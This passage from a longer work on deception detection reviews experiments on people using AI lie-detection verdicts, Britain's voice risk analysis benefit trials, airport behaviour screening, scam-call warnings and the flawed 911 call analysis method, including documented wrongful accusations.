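In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Writers could earn a £2 bonus if a later reader believed them. The researchers trained a transformer on the 1,536 usable statements and tested it on ones it had not seen. It classified 66.9% of them correctly, but it flagged 47.1% of the true statements as false, along with 80.8% of the lies.

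Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half of the statements were lies, that a correct judgment would earn them 50p, and that accusing a writer put the writer's bonus at risk. The researchers divided these judges into four groups of 510:

- Judges with no program decided alone.
- Judges in the "shown" group all saw the program's verdict, "true" or "false".
- Judges in the "for sale" group could buy the verdict for 5p.
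- Judges in the "withheld" group got the same offer, but anyone who accepted it learned that the verdict was unavailable and got a refund.

The counts below follow from the published percentages. Each group judged 255 lies and 255 true statements.

| Group | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict withheld | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
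| Verdict for sale | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Program alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

Judges without the program accused 19% of the writers, and more than half of those they accused were honest. When judges could buy the program's verdict, they accused 32%.

Only 31% of the judges who could buy the verdict did so. These 160 buyers accused 58% of the writers they judged, while the judges who didn't buy accused 20%. When the verdict was "false", 85% of the buyers accused the writer. The "withheld" group tested whether buyers were simply more suspicious people. Judges in that group who asked for the verdict and didn't get it accused 28% of writers, against 21% for those who didn't ask, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the rise to 58% therefore came from the verdict.

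Judges who saw the verdict without asking for it accepted 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "false" ones. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that a mix of two kinds of judges would explain this. If 30% of judges would ask for a verdict and accuse about 60% of the time, and the other 70% ignore the program and accuse 20% of the time, the overall accusation rate is 32%, close to the observed 30%. On this account, people who ask for a verdict already trust the program, and asking doesn't make them more trusting.

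### Judges who could overrule the program

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, used similar statements about people's plans for the coming week. They trained a classifier on word categories, then asked 586 people to rate statements not used in training on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). Some rated the statements without the classifier's score. For others the slider started at that score, and some of them could move it as far as they liked while the rest could move it by no more than 10 points.

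| Who decided | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 76% | 40% | 69% |
| Judges alone | 24% | 22% | 50% |
| Judges free to overrule the program | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 60% | 26% | 67% |

Judges who could move the slider freely ignored the program more than they corrected it. Their verdicts matched the program's on 46.8% of the statements, nearly the same as the 47.1% for judges who never saw its score.

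Some services let a program decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Involving a person didn't improve accuracy here either. On the 180 statements that the program rated 40% to 60% likely to be lies, it was right 62% of the time, while judges who could overrule it were right 55% of the time.

On the balanced test, the judges with the 10-point limit did slightly worse than the program, but a service might still prefer their verdicts. Among 10,000 callers, of whom 2% are deceiving, the program alone would flag 152 deceivers and 3,920 honest callers. The limited judges would flag 120 deceivers and 2,548 honest callers, which is 32 fewer deceivers but almost 1,400 fewer honest people. Raising the program's threshold might achieve much the same without a judge. Judges without the limit would flag 50 deceivers and 2,352 honest callers, no better than picking callers at random.

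### Confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2026), which Kleinberg and Verschuere also worked on, 373 people each judged ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines at work. The lies were embedded in otherwise true accounts. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI program on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), with scores further from zero meaning more confidence. The researchers told some participants that the program was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate, and made its verdicts right about that often. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale.

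Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the program's when it called a statement a lie, but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it called a statement true. Their ratings differed more from the program's when it labeled a statement a lie with high confidence than with low confidence, and more with the 54% program than with the 89% one. The 89% program had an accuracy index of 0.90 by itself, but participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the 54% program, the index was 0.57 for participants and 0.54 for the program, a difference that could be due to chance.

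The finding about confidence is weaker than the title suggests, partly because of the scale. Someone who always settles halfway between the program's score and zero will move 5 points from a score of −10 and 20 points from a score of −40, though they trust both verdicts equally. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because participants moved further from more confident accusations but not from more confident verdicts of "true".

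The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence accusation was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants had no way of knowing this, but toning down a confident accusation from the 54% program was still sensible, because the program was barely better than chance. Rejecting accusations was a mistake only with the 89% program, which is far more accurate than classifiers usually are on new kinds of statement.

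### Why both results can hold

The experiments agree better than their titles do. The table shows how often each party called a statement a lie.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Schenk and colleagues, verdict shown to everyone | 19% | 30% | 64% |
| Von Schenk and colleagues, people who asked for it | 28% | 58% | 66% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 23% | 24% | 58% |
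| Kleinberg and Verschuere, 10-point limit | 23% | 43% | 58% |

People who see a program's verdict accuse others of deception as often as, or more often than, people judging alone, but less often than the program flags it. A study that uses people alone as its baseline will therefore report a rise in accusations, while one that uses the program as its baseline will report that people undo the program's work.

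People move a good deal further towards the program's verdict when they have asked for it. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, and those in the 2026 study, had no choice about seeing it. Staff on a benefits line where flags appear automatically are in the same position, and might disregard many of them. A staff member who runs a check on a caller she already doubts is more like the buyers, most of whom made an accusation whenever the program flagged a lie.

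None of these experiments penalized judges more for accusing an honest person than for believing a liar, yet most judges were still reluctant to accuse. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a program may make accusing easier because judges can shift some of the responsibility onto it. That is plausible, but they didn't vary who would get the blame, and judges' requests for the verdict depended on how good they thought the program was, not on how guilty a false accusation would make them feel. An official could even have an incentive to accuse, because missing a fraud may count against her, while a false accusation harms the claimant.

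People also need to know how accurate the program is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues had people read transcripts of a television game show in which three contestants claimed the same identity and two were lying. Participants guessed who was honest, then saw an AI program's guess and could switch to it. A program that was right only 20% of the time, worse than chance, lowered their score below what they got unaided when they didn't know its accuracy. Telling them its accuracy prevented the drop. A program that was right 60% of the time improved their score whether or not they knew its accuracy. So people tend to assume an unfamiliar program is good, which is a problem if staff have seen only the vendor's accuracy figure.

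In these experiments, the people under suspicion could not reply, and judges had only the text that the program had already analysed, so they could add little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* cites a meta-analysis which found that pairing people with AI tends to help on tasks where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better. AI is usually better than people at judging lies from text alone.

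People can do better when they know things that the program doesn't. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a large field experiment in American child protection, where teams deciding which families to investigate could consult an algorithm alongside their usual information. When teams had the tool, their decisions were more efficient, and differences in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and income were half as large. The result shows what a well-informed reviewer can add, but the algorithm estimated risk and did not judge honesty, so the experiment doesn't show that such a reviewer could make up for a lie detector's errors.

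### "A human makes the final decision"

European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every legal regime of this kind relies on human oversight as the safeguard. The lie-detection experiments suggest that this safeguard can fail even though a human makes the final decision. A reviewer who trusts the program repeats its false accusations, and one who ignores it relies on her own judgment, which is about as accurate as a coin toss.

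Professionals can also defer to a machine's verdict. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI grader ended up 22% further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Younger and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI mark, although the differences between groups are uncertain. People's usual reluctance to accuse others may not have protected the students, because a harsh mark isn't an accusation of lying.

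Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they followed a discriminatory AI's advice as readily as a fair one's. If a voice classifier flagged one accent more than others, reviewers like these might not correct the disparity. Letting reviewers override the program more often wouldn't necessarily help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes judges who followed a pretrial score's recommendations 70% of the time. In sentencing, race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and black defendants received longer sentences.

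### Staff with caseloads and targets

Participants in the online experiments above had an easier job than benefit staff. Each judged between one and ten statements, and those in the 2026 study spent an average of 49 seconds per statement. Half of the statements were lies. Participants had no queue of cases and no manager counting how many they closed.

If Kleinberg and Verschuere's program screened the phone line, only about 4 of every 100 callers it flagged would be deceiving. If staff learn how their cases turn out, they may come to treat every flag as a false alarm and miss those 4. Without that feedback, they can't learn which flags to doubt. A target for finding fraud could give staff a reason to uphold flags, while a target for clearing a queue could lead them to uphold or dismiss flags depending on which takes less paperwork. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions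 for genuine oversight, including training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and no career penalty for overriding it under a throughput target. None of the lie-detection experiments varied either condition.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence from real fraud cases, though its computer program used the agency's information about claims and did not judge how claimants spoke. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 that nobody had appealed. The unemployment agency reversed 85% of the findings that the program had made alone, and still reversed 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator. Investigators may have nearly halved the error rate, but the agency doesn't say how it chose their cases, which could already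 have been stronger.

In most of the reversed cases the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud, so the program and the investigators had often been right about the overpayment but wrong about intent. Intent is hard to establish from a file, and claimants who appealed could give their side to an administrative law judge. In the year to September 2016 these judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases, and the agency acknowledged that hearings often brought out facts it had not had before.

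## Results from benefit lines, airports and scam-call warnings

Michigan's program judged claimants from their files, whereas Britain's Department for Work and Pensions helped councils judge them partly from their voices between 2007 and 2010. The British trials are informative because investigators checked some of the callers the system cleared, as well as many of those it flagged.

The department's system, which it called voice risk analysis, combined software, a script and a trained call handler. The software was the Israeli company Nemesysco's layered voice analysis, which detected neither deception nor stress in the laboratory test by Harnsberger and colleagues. Capita, an outsourcing company, held the licence for the British public sector, trained the staff and made the calls for some councils. Harrow, in London, started using the system in May 2007. Six more councils and the department's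 own job centres followed, and a second phase with 24 councils began in late 2008. The councils used the system on people who claimed help with rent or council tax, the local property tax.

### How staff scored a call

Adams, Oldfield and colleagues studied four of the councils for the department in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (2010).

1. The claimant filled in the usual paper form. Staff used it to choose straightforward cases and to leave out students, self-employed people, anyone with a second home, and claimants who seemed vulnerable.
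2. A call handler rang and read out a message that the council recorded and analysed calls using "techniques and technology" to prevent fraud. The message did not mention voices.
3. The handler asked for uncontroversial facts, such as the claimant's name and address, so that the software could set a baseline for that person's normal pitch and tone.
4. The handler read out scripted questions about the household, income and savings, some of them more than once. If the software rated an answer as risky, a message flashed on the handler's screen and a beep sounded in the earpiece. The handler was not supposed to challenge the answer.
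5. The handler asked whether everything was correct, put the claimant on hold and chose between low and high risk.

Handlers based that choice on the software, on "behaviours" they listened for, such as nervous laughter, aggression or playing for time, and on their experience of benefit claims. A senior member of Capita's staff recalled that a high-risk verdict had at first required at least six behaviours and three alerts. Handlers later relaxed this rule and used their own discretion, so the threshold probably varied between handlers.

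Low-risk claims were fast-tracked, usually without further checks. High-risk claims led to a second call with freer questions, a request for documents, a home visit or a formal interview.

The results apply only to callers whom staff thought suitable. Staff excluded the vulnerable claimants, as well as people whose poor English, strong accent or speech impediment might interfere with the software. A service that had to handle every caller could not exclude them, and might well get worse results.

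### Checking the callers

In Coventry and Doncaster, when a claim went to a second call, an officer also visited the claimant's home without knowing what the claimant had said in the first call. The department wanted to know whether handlers who suspected something were more likely to find it. The officers also visited 5% of the people on the fast track. Across all the councils, a random sample of low-risk callers went through the same checks as high-risk ones, according to Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*. The British blog had campaigned against the software for years, but it obtained the department's trial data under freedom of information law, and its figures are the most detailed available.

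Investigators checked whether the council was paying the right amount, which is easier to establish than whether the caller had lied. A claimant who had forgotten to report a small pay rise therefore counted as a success for the lie detector.

In the second phase, investigators fully investigated 1,634 flagged callers but had not followed up another 1,390 when the trials ended. Staff told the blog privately that many of those 1,390 were obviously genuine, including elderly people on fixed incomes. If so, the fully investigated callers were the more suspicious ones, and the results make the system look better than it was.

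Some claimants dropped out before anyone could check them. If a high-risk caller did not ring back for the second call within 24 hours, Barking and Dagenham sent a letter, then cancelled the claim. Staff in Coventry believed that the callers they were most worried about often failed to ring back, and they counted this as keeping bad claims out. They may often have been right, but an honest person who was ill, afraid or out of phone credit would have been counted the same way.

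### Harrow's 119 flagged callers

The press used Harrow as the main example of the system's success. The software rated 119 of Harrow's callers as high risk, or 12% of those it assessed, and investigators found that 43 of the 119 (36%) were receiving the wrong amount, according to TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*.

We can't tell whether it was useful without knowing how many of the other 870 or so callers were also receiving the wrong amount. The table shows what Harrow's figures would mean under three assumptions about that number.

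| Assumed share of unflagged callers with a wrong payment | Wrong payments missed | Share of wrong payments flagged | Share of correctly paid callers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 49% | 8% |
| 22% | 192 | 18% | 10% |
| 36% | 315 | 12% | 12% |

The figures of 119 and 43 are consistent with both the first and the last assumption. Under the first, the software flagged half of the wrong payments and few of the correct ones. Under the last, Harrow could have done as well by choosing 12% of its callers at random.

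The department's data suggest that the middle row is closest. Over both phases, investigators confirmed overpayments to 90 claimants in Harrow, and the software had flagged 16 of them, or 18%. In Lambeth, another London council, it had flagged 29 of the 192 claimants with confirmed overpayments, or 15%. The Guardian, however, had reported that the Lambeth trial caught nearly 400 fraudsters. If investigators checked only a sample of the unflagged callers, the software missed more people than these figures show.

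Harrow's other published figures are inconsistent. In May 2008 the technology news site The Inquirer reported that the software had flagged 118 of 1,559 callers and that only 24 of the 118 had their benefit reduced. The council's estimate of its savings also fell, from £420,000 in that report to £336,711 in TechRadar's and £110,000 by March 2009.

The Inquirer's article, which a blog on American social security reposted as *Lie Detectors For Social Security Claimants?* (2008), explains how the council reached the highest figure. The council assumed that 132 people who refused to complete the assessment would otherwise have cheated, as would 500 people who said that their circumstances had changed and they no longer needed the benefit. The software had rated those 500 as low risk, so either it had missed 500 people who were planning to cheat or there was no fraud among them to prevent.

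Harrow had a better argument. More than a quarter of the claimants it reviewed no longer needed the benefit, twice the usual rate, and its head of benefits, Griselda Colvin, credited "the technology and the threat of the system". The threat could work even if the technology didn't, as with the arrestees who lied less about drugs when they thought a machine was listening. But detailed questions in a phone call from the council might have produced the same confessions without any software. Most of the claimants Adams and colleagues interviewed in the other councils hadn't realised anything was analysing their voices, so the threat can't have had much effect on them.

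### Results across the councils

The department published its evaluation, *The application of Voice Risk Analysis within the Benefits System*, in November 2010. It grouped the results of 23 trials by type of call, and Ministry of Truth quotes the totals.

| Kind of call | Trials | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | No positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an existing claim | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
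| Reported change of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claim | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

If "strong" meant roughly "statistically significant", five strong results in 23 trials are more than luck would normally produce. So in some places, callers the system rated high-risk may really have been more likely to have a wrong claim. That doesn't mean the voice software worked, because experienced benefit staff chose the cases, heard the answers and made the final decision.

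Ministry of Truth also combined the results from all the trials. It labels its two main figures sensitivity and specificity, but its explanations describe different measures. According to those explanations, about 51% of the flagged callers whom investigators checked had a wrong claim, compared with about 22% of the unflagged callers they checked. The 22% figure comes from more than 5,600 checks.

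Among callers who were checked, a flag therefore seems to have more than doubled the chance of finding a wrong claim. The rate for all flagged callers could be lower, because many were never checked. If the 51% held in the second phase, about 833 of the 1,634 checked callers had a wrong claim. If none of the 1,390 unchecked callers did, the rate for all flagged callers would be 28%, not much above the 22% for callers with no flag. The true rate is probably between 28% and 51%.

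If the system flagged 750 of 10,000 callers, about the rate The Inquirer reported for Harrow, it would find between 207 and 383 wrong claims, compared with about 170 or 180 among 750 callers picked at random. At either end of that range, it would also put more than 2,000 people with wrong claims on the fast track. That was a serious problem for councils that wanted the system mainly so they could stop asking low-risk claimants for documents.

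In the worst trial, between 10% and 15% of flags were right, and in the best, more than 90% were. Ministry of Truth treats this as proof that the software was unreliable, but some of the variation would have occurred even if the software had performed identically everywhere. On the more generous figures above, it flagged about 16% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones. At those rates, about 15% of flags would be right in a council where 5% of claims were wrong, and 83% in one where 60% were wrong. Councils did differ in this way, because some reviewed only the claimants they thought most likely to have had a change in circumstances. Small samples would also add to the spread.

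Missing data weaken the comparison further. Ministry of Truth counted 39 council trials over both phases and one in the job centres. Only 31 of these trials returned usable data. The department's dataset records 297 calls and 13 callers rated high risk for Windsor and Maidenhead's whole trial, but the council itself had reported 403 calls and 17 high-risk callers after six months. The job centres withdrew after a disappointing first phase, and the evaluation seems to have left out their results.

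### The beeps

Staff who used the software every day had little faith in it. They told Adams and colleagues that it beeped at coughs, sneezes, children, televisions, the wind and the handler's own voice, and sometimes for no reason they could find. Some said a beep made them listen harder, while others said it distracted them from what the claimant was saying.

Staff ranked the use of the telephone as the most helpful part of the process for identifying ineligible claims, followed by the script, the behaviours and, last, the beeps. They had examples of the script working, such as claimants who remembered another £10,000 in savings when the handler asked at the end whether they wanted to add anything. Staff can't know how many liars they missed, so their opinions don't measure how well each part worked. But many of them had chosen to work on the trial, so they had more reason than most to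 like the technology.

An alert that sounds at random can do harm. A handler who hears one may notice a pause that she would have ignored in another caller, and since pauses count as a behaviour, the alert can help create the evidence that seems to confirm it. The home visits in Coventry and Doncaster protected against this at the second stage, because the officers didn't know what had happened on the call, but an honest claimant could still get a visit.

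Staff did like the speed. Aberdeen once processed a claim 23 minutes after the call began, while the old method could take six to eight weeks. Few of the 43 claimants in the study noticed the difference, because they had still filled in the long form and most had sent documents too. The system had rated all 43 low-risk, and the researchers couldn't interview anyone it had wrongly flagged. Most of the time saved came from not asking for evidence. A council could skip that step for simple claims without any software, then check a random sample.

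### Why the department stopped

The trials cost £2.16 million, with £460,000 spent on the first phase and £1.7 million on the second, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. The evaluation covered 45,000 calls, so the department spent about £48 on each. ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud* reported that in 2008 James Plaskitt, the minister responsible for benefit fraud, called the system "a unique weapon" against it. ITPro's *Is voice risk analysis a sound investment?* quotes another minister, Tony McNulty, who by the following stage was telling Parliament that the results "varied from pilot to pilot".

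The evaluation concluded that the evidence was "not compelling enough" to recommend the system, and a spokeswoman added that the system was not very good value for money. Asked again a year later, the Department for Work and Pensions repeated in *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) that it could not conclude the system "worked effectively and consistently" with benefits, and confirmed that it wasn't using it.

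The department had never examined the technology itself or the reliability of the handlers' judgments, so its finding did not establish that the lie detector doesn't work. It accepted that the process might work elsewhere and thought the script and training had been successful. It also warned that anyone who adopted such a system would need continuous independent monitoring, which the trials had shown to be difficult.

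Ministry of Truth argued that the department should have tested the software before spending £2 million. The department said in its defence that nobody had published research on using the technology with benefit claims, and that it was testing a whole process of which the software was only one part. It was right that a laboratory result can't settle how well a system will work on real callers. But it could have run a controlled test on real callers, for example by having some councils use the same script with the software switched off. Without that comparison, the trials could show that the package gave inconsistent results, but not which part of it had helped.

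By then, phoneticians had criticized the software. Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda studied its patent in 2007 and concluded that it threw away most of the information in speech and did simple arithmetic on the rest. They placed it "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum". Their publisher withdrew the article from its website after complaints from Nemesysco's founder, Amir Liberman, who objected that they had never tried the product. His objection has some force, since a method could still happen to work without a good theory behind it. But the British trials tested the software on thousands of calls and didn't show that it worked.

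The decision bound only the department, so councils could go on using the system, as Benefits and Work's *DWP ditches lie detector plans* pointed out, and some did. About two years later Southwark, in London, said it had caught nearly 4,000 people fraudulently claiming council tax discounts and saved over £1.4 million in four months. Ministry of Truth calculated that this would mean fraud by about one in ten of the borough's single-person households, assuming the claims were for the discount on living alone. That rate is high but possible. Like Harrow's, Southwark's figures don't show what checks on the cleared callers would have found. Local Government Lawyer later cited a Guardian report that 24 English councils had used the software or were considering it.

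### Airport officers with a checklist

The largest American programme of this kind used human judges rather than software. In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers in the United States, began training officers to spot possible terrorists by watching passengers. The officers had a list of 94 criteria, including microexpressions, the very brief facial expressions described earlier. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the programme cost $900 million between 2007 and 2013. That is a few hundred times as much as the British trials cost.

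The British department paid for a trial and then decided against the system. The American agency introduced its programme at airports without first providing scientific validation. The Skeptic reports that critics called the programme ineffective, that it led to racial profiling, and that there is no evidence such training works. Laboratory evidence for visible signs of lying is also weak.

A long checklist can make the problem worse, just as repeated calls give an honest caller more chances to be flagged. If each of the 94 signs appeared in 2% of innocent passengers, independently of the others, 85% of them would show at least one. Requiring several signs together would reduce that number. But an officer who already doubts someone can usually find a few more signs if he keeps looking, which is one way a neutral-looking list can lead to profiling.

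Attackers are presumably even rarer among airline passengers than spies are among government employees, so most people stopped would be innocent even with much more accurate judgments. Wrong payments are common on benefit lines, so checks guided by a weak signal can find a few more of them than random checks would.

The airport programme is evidence about human judgment, so it can't show how a machine would do with the same passengers. It is still relevant because some automated systems, such as iBorderCtrl's animated border guard, look for the same small facial movements. A camera can record these movements more consistently than a tired officer, but that helps only if they indicate deception.

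### Warnings about scam calls

Scam-call software, such as Google's Scam Detection for Android phones, reverses the roles by judging the stranger who calls and reporting to the person who answers. It also differs in mostly judging what the caller wants, so asking for gift cards exposes a confident, relaxed scammer as much as a nervous one.

A scam-call warning isn't, strictly speaking, a judgment that the caller is trying to deceive. It should also go off when a call-centre worker sincerely believes in the fraudulent investment she is selling.

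Some requests are such strong evidence of a scam that they overcome a low base rate. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 calls from unknown numbers are scams, 30% of scammers ask for gift cards, and one legitimate caller in 10,000 does. A warning triggered by that request would go off for 300 scams and about 10 legitimate calls, so 97% of the warnings would be right. No voice or wording cue in the earlier sections separates honest people from liars nearly as well.

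That rule would also miss 700 of the scams. To catch more, the software has to react to vaguer signs, such as urgency, a warning about the owner's bank account or a request to confirm personal details. If 80% of scammers and 3% of legitimate callers show these signs, the software will warn about 800 scams and 2,970 legitimate calls, and only 21% of its warnings will be right. The legitimate callers most likely to trigger a warning are those whom scammers imitate. A bank's real fraud team, for example, calls customers unexpectedly, tells them someone may be stealing their money and wants a quick answer.

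Google admits that its feature makes mistakes, but this doesn't show how often the feature interrupts legitimate calls. Phone owners who get mostly false warnings will probably start ignoring them, including the correct ones. Owners who trust every warning may hang up on their bank. An honest caller flagged by the software has no way to find out why the call ended.

Accuracy on transcripts can't fill this gap unless the transcripts resemble the calls people get. A developer who is short of recorded scams can generate some with a language model, but if the legitimate calls in the test are real recordings, a classifier may learn to tell written dialogue from speech, much as the hotel-review classifiers could learn to tell paid writers from guests. Generating the legitimate calls too avoids that problem, but the language model may leave out the awkward, urgent calls from banks that sound like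 fraud. Measuring false alarms therefore requires real legitimate calls, including many from banks, hospitals and delivery firms.

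## Honest people who were judged deceptive

If a bank loses a call because of a false scam warning, it can send the customer a letter instead. People recover less easily when the police or a benefit office wrongly decide that they are lying, and few of these cases are documented well enough to study. The fullest records come from the United States, where police have learned to judge from a 911 emergency call whether the caller committed the crime they are reporting.

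Officers, dispatchers and prosecutors apply this method with a printed checklist and no software. But the checklist relies on tone, pauses and choice of words, which voice analysers and text classifiers also use.

### A checklist from 100 calls

Tracy Harpster developed the method for a master's thesis in 2006, when he was a police lieutenant in Moraine, Ohio, a town that averages less than one murder a year. According to *911 Call Analysis* (Derrig, 2025), he asked police departments for 911 recordings from 100 homicide cases. In half of them the caller had confessed or been convicted, and in the other half the police had never suspected the caller or had ruled them out. He then looked for features that were more common in one half than in the other.

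Harpster chose and coded the calls himself, so his expectations could have influenced what he heard. He also tested his signs of guilt on the same calls he had used to find them. The labels have the same weakness as those in the court videos and polygraph cases in earlier sections. If detectives suspect callers who sound wrong and question them until some confess, the way those callers sounded helped determine their labels. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that almost two-thirds of the calls came from Ohio.

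In 2008 the FBI sent a version of the study to police departments in a bulletin with about 200,000 readers. The journal article called the work exploratory, but the bulletin didn't. Harpster and Susan Adams, an FBI instructor whose lecture had inspired him, later turned the signs into a one-page form, the Considering Offender Probability in Statements (COPS) Scale. It has 38 signs of guilt and 15 of innocence. Harpster teaches it in an eight-hour class that costs up to $3,500.

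Some of the supposed signs of guilt are hard to take seriously. A caller who says "hi" is considered too polite. "Huh?" and "blood" count as signs of guilt, but "bleeding" doesn't. A Michigan police chief thought a man who had found his mother and sister dead "made the mistake of saying 'I need help'". One prosecutor advised colleagues to point out to juries both "lack of emotion" and "over emotion", which makes it very hard for an innocent caller to sound right.

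### What other researchers found

The first independent test, a 2019 study at James Madison University, found that seven of the nine signs it examined pointed the expected way. According to McGill University's review of the research, the study was a master's thesis based on only 50 calls, nearly half of them from Virginia.

*911 What's Your Emergency?* (Miller, Merola and colleagues, 2021) examined 175 calls. In 131 the caller was reporting a suicide or a homicide in which they had no part, and in 44 the caller was the killer. The signs of deception in these calls overlapped little with those found in earlier studies. According to a policy brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), only four of the 28 signs tested had a measurable relationship with the caller's involvement, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual significance threshold. Honest callers were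 more likely to tell the dispatcher that the victim was dead, although Harpster's students learn to treat this "acceptance of death" as a sign of guilt. Most of the calls came from military police cases, so the sample wasn't typical.

Two peer-reviewed studies tested the whole scale in February 2025. In *Evaluation of the 911 considering offender probability in statements scale* (2025), police officers used it to judge whether callers had caused the death or injury they were reporting. The officers often disagreed about which signs a call contained, and they misjudged the caller's guilt in about four calls out of ten. Every sign on the scale predicted the officers' verdicts, but most didn't predict the truth, and several were more common among the callers they were supposed to rule out. *Validity concerns of the Considering Offender Probability Statements Scale* (2025) found that the scale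 could not separate honest from dishonest callers in 100 homicide calls. The study also found that independent researchers had consistently reported smaller effects than the scale's creators, some of whose results looked improbably large.

Harpster tells police that one in three people who call 911 to report a death is a murderer. In his thesis, the figure was one in five, and ProPublica could find no support for one in three. Even if one in three were correct, and officers using the scale were right about 60% of both guilty and innocent callers, they would accuse 200 murderers and 267 innocent people among 1,000 callers. If one caller in 20 were a murderer, they would accuse 30 murderers and 380 innocent people, so about 7% of their accusations would be correct.

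Adams defends the method by saying that investigators should consider the signs in combination and alongside the facts of the case. The 2025 studies did test the signs in combination. Harpster says that other researchers failed because they had only read the book and hadn't taken his class. That is possible, but according to its cover, the book teaches readers the skill, and he has refused to share the data needed to check the method.

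A few cues may still differ between honest and dishonest callers. O'Donnell, Forbes and colleagues (2024) found that callers who were hiding their part in a death made more self-handicapping statements and described more physical sensations, while honest callers were more likely to correct themselves spontaneously. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes another study of homicide calls that found a cluster of behaviours that may indicate lying. These findings are better evidence than the checklist but are much like the faint cues from laboratory studies. They also do little to help a widow in Colorado whose call Harpster and Adams analysed, counting it against her that she kept interrupting herself.

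### Thirty-nine signs of guilt

ProPublica describes the case of Kathy Carpenter, a 56-year-old bank teller who found her friend Nancy Pfister dead in a closet near Aspen, Colorado, in February 2014. Carpenter called 911 while speeding towards the police station, wailing between her words.

1. Kirby Lewis, an agent with the Colorado Bureau of Investigation and one of Harpster's earliest students, analysed the call. He noted that Carpenter had said "help me", interrupted herself, mentioned Pfister's dog and not given the address at once. When the dispatcher asked whether there was a defibrillator in the house, she had paused and said, "Is there what?"
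2. Lewis counted 39 signs of guilt and none of innocence.
3. Police arrested Carpenter eight days later, and newspapers and television stations published her mugshot.
4. She spent three months in jail, until someone else confessed to the murder.

The number 39 makes the evidence look much stronger than it was. The woman was driving fast and had just found a body, so panic alone could explain most of the signs Lewis noted. They were therefore not separate pieces of evidence. It's unclear how much the analysis contributed to the decision to arrest her, since the police presumably had other reasons.

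Carpenter lost her job, her savings and her home, and a lender repossessed her car. Doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. She moved in with her mother on the other side of the state, and she disguises herself in public because people still call her a murderer. No court convicted her, so there was no verdict to overturn. Lewis went on to analyse more than two dozen calls for other departments.

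ProPublica documented more than 100 cases in 26 states in which Harpster's method played a pivotal role in an arrest, prosecution or conviction, and thought the true number was probably much higher. The count surely includes some guilty callers, and nobody has established how many were innocent.

In Missouri, a jury convicted Russ Faria of murdering his wife after a dispatch supervisor testified that his frantic 911 call sounded staged. He won an appeal, and at the second trial the judge cut the supervisor's testimony short. The court acquitted Faria, who had by then spent three and a half years in prison. The supervisor said at the second trial that Harpster's class had taught her to evaluate calls, though the prosecutor has said she didn't know of his work until after the first trial.

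*From Caller to Suspect* (Bean, Wulff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case of Thomas Perez. A dispatcher thought "something was off" about his call because he seemed unconcerned and rambled. Perez later confessed to murdering his father, who turned up alive a few days afterwards. Even then, officers kept looking for another victim because of how Perez had sounded. Nothing suggests that the dispatcher was using Harpster's checklist, so the same mistake can start with an ordinary hunch.

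Jessica Logan is in prison in Illinois for killing her baby son, but her case is still in dispute. Injustice Watch reports that a detective with Harpster's training listened to her call and decided she was probably guilty before the coroner had announced a cause of death. He later testified about his analysis. In 2024 the Illinois Supreme Court considered a different complaint, that officials had not read Logan her rights before having her re-enact the death. It refused her a new trial and called the remaining evidence overwhelming, according to Effingham Radio's *No New Trial for Decatur Woman Convicted of Killing Son* (2024).

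### How a false judgment spreads

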